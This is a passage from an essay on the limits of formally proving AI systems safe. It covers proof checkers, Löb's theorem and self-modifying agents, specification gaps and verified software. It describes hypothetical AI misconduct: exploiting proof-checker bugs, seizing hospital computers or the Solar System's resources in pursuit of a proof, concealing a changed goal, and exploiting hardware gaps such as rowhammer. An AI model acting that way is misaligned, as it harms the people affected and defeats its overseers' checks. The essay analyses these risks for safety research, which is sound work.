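The worry became more practical in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs, and that people found several in the small core program that checks Lean proofs, as well as in other checkers. Some people wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI try this unasked, but he wrote a checker called con-leche partly in response. It comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Someone still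 has to check that proof, so Yampolskiy's regress remains, but an error would now have to get past con-leche and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages.

A file that contains a proof can also be dangerous. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says Anthropic asked him to examine 13 million lines of AI-generated Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem. He opened them in an isolated part of his computer because compiling unknown code can in theory delete files. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checkers on an exported copy that could not execute anything. The laboratory should treat the output of $S$ with similar care.

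All four points on the list are about the theorem and the code, and they would be equally true if Claude had broken into other computers during those six weeks to speed up its work. Nobody had to prove beforehand that Claude would succeed, but Lean also provided no information about how Claude behaved.

### The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky gave the name "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" to the story about the AI that turns the Solar System into computers. He recalled first hearing this version of the story from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Yudkowsky saw two ways the catastrophe could happen.

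In one scenario, the AI is trying to carry out people's requests, and proving the hypothesis is only a means to that end. It fails to notice that its plan would hurt the people who made the request, because it either lacks some knowledge or spends too little computation on the consequences. Yudkowsky thought simple rules would help, such as checking a plan more thoroughly if it affects many grams of matter. He also expected that an AI able to convert the Solar System could see what was wrong with doing so, and that smaller mistakes of this kind would show up in the laboratory first.

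In the other case, designers make the proof the AI's only ultimate goal. Yudkowsky considered this extremely reckless because it leaves out why people want a proof. They want someone to be there to receive it, and they don't want it badly enough to kill six billion people.

The laboratory's aim claim describes a reckless AI, because the goal of finding a passing molecule gives the AI no reason to avoid taking a hospital's computers. Proving the aim claim would therefore be alarming unless the laboratory had also proved the harm claim.

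The real proof required a lot of computing but nowhere near a Solar System's worth, so seizing more hardware was unnecessary. This makes the story less plausible for a system that stops once it has an answer, but it is less reassuring about one that keeps looking for small improvements. Yudkowsky pointed out that converting the Solar System may add very little to what an AI achieves and still be worthwhile to it, if nothing in its goals favours leaving things as they are. An AI that wanted to be as certain as possible of its proof could always check it again on a bigger computer, and Lean would accept the proof whether or not it did.

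### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A checker compares a proof with a formal statement, and the statement may be wrong. Buzzard gives an example in Xena. Someone who wants to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean might state that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ if $n$ is at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

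This mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier is more dangerous. In November 2025, Aristotle, a theorem-proving AI from Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for Erdős Problem 124. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers, but in two of them he left out a condition. Without it, the problem follows from a known result. Aristotle proved this easy version within hours. In an online discussion, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Buzzard urged people to have an expert confirm the formal statement before they celebrated. The proof was valid, but it did not settle the harder problem stated in the remaining paper.

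Erdős Problem 728 had a similar fault, which is simple enough to show in full. It concerns whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$ for which

$$a!\,b! \ \text{ divides } \ n!\,(a+b-n)!$$

where $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. The question is whether $a + b$ can exceed $n$ by more than $C \log n$, for any constant $C$, while $a$ and $b$ both stay above a small fixed fraction of $n$. As written, the question has a trivial answer. If $a = b = n$, both products equal $n! \cdot n!$, and $a + b$ exceeds $n$ by $n$, which is more than $C \log n$ once $n$ is large. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a library of open problems in Lean, reports that the original source had left out an upper limit on $a + b$. The corrected version requires $a + b$ to be less than $n + C' \log n$ for a second constant $C'$, which excludes the trivial answer for large $n$.

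*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle on 4 January 2026. The problem's wording on its website was still vague, so it was unclear whether Erdős had meant the version that the proof settled. Two days later Aristotle produced another formal proof, building on a response from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and mathematicians came to regard the problem as solved.

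Such faults are common enough to matter. *h1* (2026) reports eight results on open problems by a theorem-proving AI of the same name. For two of them, the researchers first had to repair the problem statement, one of which had measured a property of the wrong graph. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard writes that in about 38 of those, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, though he adds that OpenAI never claimed it did.

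Careful reading can catch an error in a formal statement, and for Fermat's Last Theorem it takes a minute. But the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions in addition to Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a faulty list of groups would probably have made the theorem false.

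The laboratory's test program could have a fault of the same sort, and a powerful search would probably find it. Suppose one molecule in $10^{60}$ binds as it should, while one in $10^{40}$ passes only because of a rounding error. The $2 \times 10^{90}$ candidates then include $10^{20}$ false passes for every real one. If $S$ finds both kinds equally easily, its answer will almost certainly be useless, even though the success claim is true. A less powerful search would have the same problem if it found anything, but it would be more likely to find nothing.

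### Answers that only the world can test

Even if the test program has no faults, a molecule that passes may not cure anybody, and no program can prove from the 300-bit description whether it will. Hutter says his own algorithm does not help at all with poorly specified problems. A certificate has the same limitation, since it can only show that an answer meets a specification. How closely a specification can match human benefit is a separate problem.

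People can test the molecule in a clinical trial, but a trial takes years, exposes its participants to the risk it is meant to measure, and leaves some uncertainty. If none of 3,000 participants suffers a certain side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Some tasks don't even allow a trial. If people asked $S$ for a plan to cool the planet, they could test parts of it on computers and on a small scale, but they would have to carry out the complete plan to find out whether it works.

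## Proving what a system aims at

People who can't test a plan to cool the planet before carrying it out have to rely on what they know about the system that wrote it. At a minimum, they would like to know whether it was trying to do what they asked. Yudkowsky hoped this could be proved. Goertzel's blog page *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that the proof would cover only what happens inside a computer chip, where events are highly deterministic, and not whether outcomes in the physical universe are good. One would try to prove that "this AI will try to maximize this goal function given its beliefs", and that the AI will keep this entire property, including the part about keeping it, as it modifies itself.

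This is the aim claim plus a clause about self-modification. Without that clause, the proof can be easy. Suppose $S$ generates candidate molecules, estimates each one's chance of passing, and always tests the one with the highest estimate next. A programmer can prove that it does so from a few lines of code, much as one proves that a program sorts a list. The proof doesn't depend on how good the estimates are, so the words "given its beliefs" make the claim much easier to prove but also much weaker.

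The proof also requires a program whose goal and beliefs can be located in the code. A neural network with a trillion parameters has no line of code that picks the option with the highest score on a goal. To prove that such a network tries to find a passing molecule, someone would first need to define mathematically what it means for a network to try.

### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

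Someone who plays chess against a strong program can't foresee its moves but can confidently expect to lose. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, points out that the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its move on each turn, only that it would try to win. He also offers a short proof that no human can predict every decision of an AI smarter than all humans. A person who could do so could make the same decisions and would be equally smart, which contradicts the assumption. The proof doesn't rule out predicting many of the decisions, and it doesn't account for predictions made with a computer. Anyone who runs a copy of a chess program on a faster machine can predict every move without being good at chess.

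People expect a strong chess program to win because of its record and what they know about its design, not because anyone has proved that it will. That expectation can be wrong, as when Deep Blue lost one of its six games against Kasparov in their 1997 match. A proof that the program would win would have to cover every reply an opponent could make. But a programmer can prove that the program makes only legal moves, or that it always plays the move with the highest score in its own search, without knowing what those moves will be.

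An AI that designs a better version of itself has the same problem as its developers. It can't foresee everything the new version will do, because if it could, it would have little need for the new version. Yampolskiy quotes a principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, that an agent must be able to approve another agent's design without knowing exactly what that agent will do.

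### A trillion changes to one program

Yudkowsky's reason for wanting proofs about self-modification was mostly arithmetic. If each of $N$ changes independently has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is

$$1 - (1-p)^N \approx Np \quad \text{when } Np \text{ is small}$$

To keep the total risk to 1% over $N = 10^{12}$ changes, each change can have a failure chance of only about $10^{-14}$. If the chance were one in a billion per change, the probability that nothing goes wrong over all trillion changes would be about $10^{-434}$.

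Testing can't establish such small probabilities. Showing with 95% confidence that a change fails less than once in $10^{14}$ cases takes about $3 \times 10^{14}$ tests without a failure. At a million tests a second, that is almost ten years for each change, and the tests must also resemble the situations the system will later meet. Yudkowsky argued for proofs when he presented the draft of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), which he wrote with the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff. A proof is as strong as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, each step in a long series of proofs adds no significant new risk. He denied that the aim was a feeling of absolute safety.

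A risk of at most $10^{-14}$ per change keeps the total risk over a trillion changes to 1% or less, whether or not the failures are independent, because the total cannot exceed the sum of the individual risks. Risks this low are necessary only if the failures are independent and about equally likely. Suppose instead that one program checks all the changes. It has a 1% chance of containing a fatal fault, and otherwise every change it approves is safe. The total risk after a trillion changes is then 1%, although any single change may have a risk of almost 1%. Proofs are meant to produce this situation by concentrating the risk in the axioms, the checker and the hardware.

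The total risk can also stay small if the risk from each change shrinks fast enough. If the first change has a 1% chance of failing, the next 0.1%, the next 0.01% and so on, the chance that any of them ever fails is below 1.2%. A more general argument uses a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 means a catastrophe from which the system can't recover. If the score starts at 0.99 and no change lowers its expected value, the probability of ever reaching 0 is at most 1%, because a score with a maximum of 1 can average 0.99 only if it is above 0 at least 99% of the time. But somebody would have to define this score and show that every change meets the condition, which may be as hard as proving the changes safe.

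People can undo many mistakes. If a change slows $S$ or makes it crash, they will probably notice and restore the old version. A change to the goal is more dangerous because the altered system would judge all later changes by the new goal and might have no reason to report the error. The case for proof is therefore strongest for the few parts of a program that represent the goal or decide which changes to accept. Most of the trillion changes need not touch those parts.

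### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is a design in which every change to the machine's code needs a proof. According to Schmidhuber's survey *2006* (2007), its initial software contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a formal goal, such as its expected total future reward. The software also includes a proof searcher, which generates pairs of a proof and a program. When the searcher finds a valid proof that running the program will serve the goal, the machine runs the program, which rewrites the machine's code. *Goedel Machines* adds that a rewrite may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

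The machine has to prove that rewriting now is better than continuing to search. With $u$ for the reward,

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{rewrite now}] > \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{keep searching}]$$

*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) calls each rewrite "globally optimal" because the machine must first prove that it isn't useful to keep looking for alternatives, taking into account the chance of finding a better rewrite later. The rewrite is optimal relative to the axioms and compared with continuing to search. A much better program may exist that the searcher would have taken too long to find.

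If $S$ were a Gödel machine, it could probably accept a routine that returns the same estimates in half the time, because the proof involves only the two pieces of code. A new rule about which side groups to try first would be harder to prove useful. It might lead to a passing molecule much sooner, but the reason would lie in the chemistry, and $S$ may not find a proof. *Goedel Machines* plays down this limitation on the grounds that if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either". But people often improve programs without proof, as the researchers on the Pythagorean triples problem did when they tuned their solver by hand.

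Yudkowsky said the machine's criterion for rewriting itself is underspecified. To compare its options, the machine has to predict what its proof searcher will find later and how the rewritten machine will use its own searcher. It would have to approve future rewrites it has not yet seen, on the grounds that the new version will make them only after proving them useful. A formal system generally can't use this reasoning about its own proofs, even though the reasoning seems good.

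### Löb's theorem and the successor

The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $F$ be a formal system with at least the strength of Peano arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement "$F$ proves $\varphi$", which logicians can express in the language of $F$ itself. Löb's theorem is that

$$\text{if } F \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \quad \text{then } F \vdash \varphi$$

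$F$ can prove "if $F$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" only when it can prove $\varphi$ itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) summarises this by saying that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

The proof relies on three facts about $F$. If $F$ proves a statement, it also proves that it does so. It proves that whenever an implication and its premise both have proofs, so does the conclusion. And it proves $\Box\varphi \to \Box\Box\varphi$ for every $\varphi$. By Gödel's method of self-reference, there is also a sentence $\psi$ that amounts to "if $F$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$", so $F$ proves that $\psi$ is equivalent to $\Box\psi \to \varphi$. Now assume that $F$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Then $F$ proves each of these lines:

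1. $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$. If $\psi$ has a proof, then so does the equivalent statement $\Box\psi \to \varphi$. Its premise $\Box\psi$ also has a proof, by the fact about $\Box\Box$, and so $\varphi$ has one.
2. $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, from line 1 and the assumption.
3. $\psi$, because it is equivalent to line 2.
4. $\Box\psi$, because $F$ has just proved $\psi$.
5. $\varphi$, from lines 2 and 4.

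Suppose that $S$ takes an action only after proving in $F$ that the action is safe. It considers handing the search over to a faster successor $S'$ that follows the same rule. From the code of $S'$, $S$ can prove that $S'$ will take an action $b$ only if $\Box\,\mathrm{safe}(b)$. To approve $S'$, it needs $\mathrm{safe}(b)$ without the box. The missing step is

$$\Box\,\mathrm{safe}(b) \to \mathrm{safe}(b)$$

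and by Löb's theorem $F$ proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. In general, $S$ would therefore have to check in advance every action that $S'$ might take, which defeats the purpose of building $S'$. It would reject even an exact copy of itself on a faster chip. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

The laboratory's logicians don't face the same obstacle, because they can use a stronger system than the one they give to $S$. ZF proves that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true of the whole numbers. If $S$ and all its successors act only on proofs in Peano arithmetic, and safety is a statement about numbers, they can prove in ZF that the whole chain is safe. The logicians could then permit $S$ to build any successor that keeps this rule, without requiring a further proof from $S$. But under this arrangement, no successor may adopt a better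 rule or stronger axioms.

A time limit also helps. If $S'$ has time to use only proofs of up to $n$ symbols, $S$ needs only the weaker statement that an action is safe if $F$ proves it safe in at most $n$ symbols. Systems such as Peano arithmetic and ZF can prove this for any particular $n$, by the same argument that gives short proofs that such a system has no contradiction of length $n$. The length of the proof again grows polynomially with $n$.

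So for a finite task, the obstacle becomes the length of the proof. If proving that a successor limited to $n$ symbols can be trusted took $n^2$ symbols, for example, a system able to handle $10^{18}$ symbols could approve a successor limited to $10^9$, which could approve one limited to about 30,000, and the next would be down to fewer than 200. A proof length proportional to $n$ would allow many more generations. However, the proof of trust cannot be much shorter than the proofs it covers, because a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Andrew Critch proved in 2016, applies in that case.

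### Ways round the obstacle and their prices

One approach uses a sequence of theories. The first, $F_0$, is Peano arithmetic, and each $F_{k+1}$ adds to $F_k$ the axiom that whatever $F_k$ proves is true. An AI that reasons in $F_{100}$ can approve a successor that reasons in $F_{99}$. But each generation is logically weaker than the one before, and after a hundred rewrites the AI cannot approve another successor.

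An AI that approved its successors too easily would have a different problem, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an AI has to make sure that a button eventually gets pressed. If it could prove that tomorrow's version of itself is reliable, it could leave the job to that version, confident that the button will get pressed. But every later version could reason the same way, and then the button would never get pressed. A deadline removes the paradox, because the last version before the deadline can't leave the job to anyone.

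Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, which approve similar successors in turn. They showed that technical methods can avoid the Löbian obstacle in some settings, including environments that are deterministic but partly unknown. They called their extension to uncertain environments "very crude" and left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions. Part of the difficulty is that new observations can lower a probability but can't invalidate a proof. An agent therefore can't rely on a conclusion just because its successor once considered it probable.

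A designer can also forbid some self-modifications. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) lets the successor think but not act, so that the original system approves individual conclusions instead of everything the successor might ever do. For self-modification, this could mean that the machine may rewrite only certain parts of its code. Goertzel's GOLEM design is similar. A fixed component rates how well each possible future meets the goal, and another fixed program looks for better predictors, search methods and programs to act on. Goertzel conjectured that one could prove the system keeps this structure, provided the goal component works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He published no proof and called the theorems he had sketched "pretty weak".

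#### Probabilities instead of proofs

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which is about proof, does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the same year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that a system can assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, without contradiction. One such statement is "the system gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the system could determine its own probabilities exactly, it would contradict itself. A probability below one half would make the sentence true, so the system would have to give it a probability of one, while a probability of one half or more would make it false, so the system would have to give it a probability of zero. The solution is to assign exactly one half and let the system determine this value to any desired precision but never exactly,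 so that it can never tell whether the value is slightly below one half. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that no feasible computation can carry out this scheme.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a scheme that a computer can run in principle and that treats the probability of a mathematical statement as a market price. Trading programs buy and sell claims that pay $1 if the statement is true. The scheme adjusts the prices each day so that no efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the formal system $F$ is consistent, the day-$n$ price of "$F$ has no proof of a contradiction in $n$ or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as $n$ grows, even if nobody has proved the statement. A logical inductor can therefore come to rely on a formal system, and on its own future prices, without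 the kind of proof that Löb's theorem rules out.

The guarantees of logical induction apply only in the long run. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. This is a serious weakness for a search with a fixed time limit, as it was for Legg's predictors. Logical induction also provides beliefs but no rule for acting on them. Demski and Martín Soto tried to add a suitable decision rule, but this did not lead to a theorem about stable agents.

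Other proposals give up certainty or change the logic. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers programs that estimate quantities from incomplete arguments and revise the estimates when better arguments arrive. It suggests that such a program could trust itself, so that given an argument that some further argument exists, it would revise its estimate before seeing the further argument. This is a plausible conjecture rather than a theorem, and the estimates would not be proofs, because later arguments could overturn them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own knowledge, and proposes two logics that avoid this. Any such repair must weaken either one of the principles behind Löb's theorem or the principle that whatever an agent knows is true.

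#### When an agent has no reason to change itself

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent would gain nothing by changing itself. Even an agent that has a clear goal and doesn't rely on proofs can gain by doing so. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that considers only its present situation refuses to pay after heads, because paying would just lose it $10. Before the toss, however, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. If the agent can rewrite its own code at that point, it will want to replace its decision rule.

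The agents in the paper follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. They pay the $10 and have no need to rewrite themselves. One theorem covers an agent that doesn't know exactly what it will do later. If it could rewrite itself today to force a certain action tomorrow, that action couldn't be better than the best one available tomorrow. The agent knows that tomorrow it will choose whatever it then considers best, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself.

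The theorem assumes that an agent's rewards depend on what it does, not on how it thinks. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one situation, and it may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also judge the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call the restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe" and the results mathematical sketches. The theorem shows only that the agent doesn't prefer to modify itself, so an indifferent agent might still do so.

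*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes that builds on the paper, relaxes the assumption about the later choice. If the agent's estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$, then no self-modification looks better to it by more than $\varepsilon$. But for the agent to become stable, the error has to shrink to zero uniformly over all possible modifications as the agent learns.

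### Ten dollars or five

An agent that decides by proving things about its own actions can go wrong without making any mistake in its logic. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. A $5 note and a $10 note are on a table, and an agent that wants money may take one. Let $\varphi$ be the statement

$$(\text{takes } \$5 \to \text{gets } \$5) \ \text{ and } \ (\text{takes } \$10 \to \text{gets } \$0)$$

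The agent looks for a proof of $\varphi$ in $F$ for up to $N$ steps. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. This seems harmless because $\varphi$ looks false.

Suppose that a proof of $\varphi$ within the limit exists. Then the agent finds it and takes the $5, so it gets $5, and the first part of $\varphi$ is true. The second part is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. This argument uses only the agent's code, so $F$ can prove that if $\varphi$ has a proof within the limit, then $\varphi$ is true. That is the premise of Löb's theorem. For large enough $N$, Critch's version of the theorem implies that $F$ does prove $\varphi$ within the limit, so the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

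The proof is valid, but its conclusion, that the agent gets nothing if it takes the $10, is true only because the agent never takes the $10. The agent needed to know what would happen if it did, and the "if" of standard logic doesn't express that. An agent that looks for proofs about both notes and takes the one with the higher proven value can fail in the same way if it finds the misleading proof first.

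One repair is to make the agent defy proofs about its own choices. If it finds a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately. A consistent $F$ then can't contain such a proof. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) warns that defying proofs leads to another problem, called the troll bridge. Suppose a troll will destroy a bridge if and only if the agent crosses it while $F$ is inconsistent. If $F$ proved that crossing leads to destruction, the agent would prefer not to cross. It would then cross only if $F$ also proved that it wouldn't. That proof would contradict the agent's actual behaviour and make $F$ inconsistent, so the troll would destroy the bridge. By Löb's theorem, $F$ therefore proves that crossing leads to destruction. If $F$ is consistent, the agent refuses to cross a safe bridge.

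In the five-and-ten problem, a version of the aim claim holds, because the agent takes the option its own reasoning favours. But it ends up with half the money it could have had. The laboratory can avoid this failure fairly easily, because a search for molecules doesn't require $S$ to prove anything about its own decisions. The failure matters for a system that has to reason about its own code, as a Gödel machine does.

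### Critics of the idealised models

In the online discussion that followed Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, a critic objected that there are so many possible models of self-improving AI that work on any one of them will almost certainly be irrelevant. One could also model such an AI on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that adjusts its scoring rules based on which ones win more games. The critic thought it better to wait until people know what advanced AI will look like, and then develop safety methods for it.

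Learned systems have since given this objection more force. A trained network stores no axioms, and nobody has to prove a theorem before training changes its parameters. Developers make many such changes and then test the result. This practice doesn't refute the arithmetic about a trillion changes, because people can discard a badly trained network before they use it. But nobody can currently prove what these systems aim at because nobody can locate the goal inside the network, not because of the Löbian obstacle.

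Yudkowsky replied that the models were unrealistic on purpose. He granted that the tiling paper is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", and that first-order logic is a poor way to represent most of the world outside a computer chip. He compared the models to a method for playing perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a method is a long way from Deep Blue, but he argued that someone who can't describe it is too confused about chess to build a real chess program. A precise model also lets people say exactly what it can't do, such as handle probabilities. He admitted that nobody can be certain the analogy holds for self-modifying AI.

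For chess, the step from the ideal method to a real program was short. The ideal method examines every continuation to the end of the game, and Deep Blue examined as many as it could before it had to move. The step from an agent that proves theorems about its successors to a trained network is much less clear. Demski and colleagues also work with idealised agents, because they think starting with the easiest case is best. They write that theorems of this kind "have a long way to go" before they can provide significant practical advice.

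## From a proof about a program to a claim about human benefit

Suppose researchers overcome these difficulties and the laboratory obtains a valid proof that $S$ meets its specification. It still can't conclude that $S$ will benefit anyone. With $E^*$ for the environment in which $S$ will really run, the complete argument has three premises:

1. For every $E$ in $W$, $\mathrm{run}(S, E, T) \models \varphi$.
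2. $E^*$ is in $W$.
3. Every run that satisfies $\varphi$ benefits people and does them no harm.

Only the first premise is a theorem about $S$. The premise that the world model includes the real environment is a claim about physics, biology and whatever else might affect the run, and the premise that the specification matches what people want is a claim about people. Evidence can support both claims, but no proof checker can confirm them. An engineer might derive the claim about the environment from a more detailed world model, but someone would then have to show that this model is true.

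If Goertzel's aliens, who destroy any planet that produces a sufficiently intelligent being, exist but are missing from $W$, the second premise is false. In *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent*, Goertzel compares such proofs to one a physicist in the 1800s could have given, using the laws accepted at the time, that nuclear weapons were impossible. He also imagines a case in which the world model is nearly perfect. If the people whom the AI serves were programs on the same computer, its designers would have an exact description of its surroundings, but somebody outside could still attack the computer.

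### A specification for a safe treatment

The laboratory's test program checks how strongly a molecule binds to certain proteins, but patients want a treatment that is safe and works. The laboratory's logician could try to write that down with the help of a computer model of how drugs spread through the body. Let $H$ be a set of modelled patients who differ in age, weight and kidney function. For a molecule $m$, let $c_q(m,h,t)$ be its concentration in organ $q$ of patient $h$ after $t$ hours of treatment, and $L_q(m)$ the highest concentration that leaves cells from that organ unharmed. Let $b(m,h,t)$ be the fraction of the target protein that the molecule blocks. A first attempt, for a treatment of 90 days and a list of twelve organs, is

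$$\text{for every } h \in H,\ q \text{ and } t \leq 2160: \quad c_q(m,h,t) \leq L_q(m)$$

$$\text{for every } h \in H \text{ and } 24 \leq t \leq 2160: \quad b(m,h,t) \geq 0.8$$

A program can check both conditions hour by hour, and they would exclude many poisons but not a drug like thalidomide. Doctors gave it to pregnant women as a sedative in the late 1950s, and more than 10,000 babies were born with malformed limbs or other defects. The list contains only the patient's organs, and the women's were largely unaffected. The logician can add the unborn child to the list, but mainly because people learned from thalidomide to check for such harm.

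The formulas have other gaps. They track only $m$, although the liver turns many drugs into other substances, some of them toxic. They cover only 90 days, so a tumour that appears ten years later doesn't count. And they count blocking the protein as success, which may not help the patient. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. When researchers later compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs, even though they suppressed irregular heartbeats.

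The specification is too strict in other places. It would rule out most chemotherapy because the treatment damages healthy organs, even though many cancer patients reasonably accept that damage.

Terfenadine, a hay fever drug, illustrates a fault in a world model instead. Normally the liver converts almost all of it into a harmless substance before it reaches the heart. Some antifungal drugs block the enzyme that does this, and a few patients who took one of them with terfenadine developed fatal heart rhythms. If nobody in $H$ takes an antifungal drug, the conclusion is false for some real patients even though the proof is correct for every modelled one.

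A perfect model of every patient, including everything they eat and take, would correct the mistake about terfenadine. It wouldn't help with thalidomide, because the formulas leave out the child. More computing power and better biology can improve $W$, but $\varphi$ improves only when somebody notices an omission. Goertzel suspects that the really hard part of designing a beneficial AI is updating its goals as the world changes while preserving their original spirit, which he calls very subjective.

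### How "provably secure" codes break

Cryptographers have decades of experience with proofs whose conclusions sound stronger than they are. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew on that experience in his 2013 essay *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. One of his examples is an encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979.

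The owner of the system chooses two large secret primes and publishes their product $n$. To send the owner a number, a sender squares it, divides by $n$ and sends the remainder. Anyone who knows the primes can recover the number by taking a square root in this arithmetic. Rabin proved that anyone else who could do so efficiently could also find the primes. People assume that finding them is hard for large $n$, but nobody has proved it.

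In the proof, we pick a random number $r$ and ask the supposed code-breaker for a square root of the remainder when $r^2$ is divided by $n$. This remainder usually has four square roots, and the code-breaker can't tell which of them is $r$. About half the time it returns a root $s$ that is neither $r$ nor $n - r$, and then $r - s$ is divisible by exactly one of $n$'s two prime factors. For $n = 77$ and $r = 10$, the remainder is 23. Another square root of 23 is 45, and 10 and 45 differ by 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77.

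Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system becomes much easier to break if an attacker can trick the owner into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. The proof shows how. The attacker sends 23, the owner replies with 45, and the attacker calculates the primes. Rabin's theorem remains true, but its world model doesn't include an owner who decrypts messages chosen by an attacker.

Other attacks also used information the proofs had left out. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of the RSA encryption system by studying the error messages it sent after failed attempts. Other attackers measure how much power a computer uses, or the radiation it gives off, while it handles a secret key. Muehlhauser adds a case in which the proof was wrong. Boldyreva and colleagues published a "provably secure" signature scheme in 2007, and Hwang and colleagues broke it two years later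 because its four-page proof contained an error nobody had noticed. Proof checkers now catch most errors of that kind, but they don't detect attacks that a proof fails to consider.

Muehlhauser concludes that nobody can build a "provably friendly" AI in the strongest sense. He thinks friendliness is harder to specify than security because it requires a good deal of philosophy, which people are bad at. MIRI still wanted proofs, on the view that an advanced AI might work if people prove it correct but definitely won't otherwise. The claim that an unproven AI definitely won't work goes well beyond his evidence, since engineers use plenty of software without such proofs and much of it works.

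### Where the bugs in verified software are

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always follows an abstract description of what the kernel should do. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, the proof covers 7,500 of 8,700 lines of C and is itself about 200,000 lines long. The group puts the whole project, including design and programming, at about 25 person-years. The usual figure for the verification alone is 20.

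A kernel of this kind could help the laboratory with part of its harm claim, that $S$ uses only its own share of one computer. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proof's assumptions. The hardware must work as the model predicts and must not have been tampered with. About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM chips, and another 1,200 lines that start the kernel, must be correct. Devices such as network cards, which can write to memory without going through the processor, must be absent or well behaved. The proof that secrets don't leak also assumes that the model includes every channel through which they could leak. The seL4 developers know this is false, because a program can reveal a secret through the time it takes to respond, and the proof doesn't cover timing.

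Most programs have no reason to exploit such gaps, but a powerful optimiser might. In 2014, researchers showed that a program that reads rows of a memory chip very rapidly can change bits in neighbouring rows it has no access to. The program executes only legal instructions, so a proof that assumes the memory works properly doesn't rule out the attack.

The list of assumptions is still a great advantage, because people can examine a few specific points instead of searching thousands of lines for mistakes. The parts that proofs cover also do well in tests. seL4 cites researchers who tested compilers, which translate C into machine code, for errors that produce wrong output. They devoted about six processor-years to trying to find one in CompCert, a compiler that comes with a proof. As of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they tested in which they had found no such error.

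Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern. They studied three verified programs that run on several computers at once and keep their data consistent. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and operating system | 11 | The server expected every request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when one arrived in parts. |
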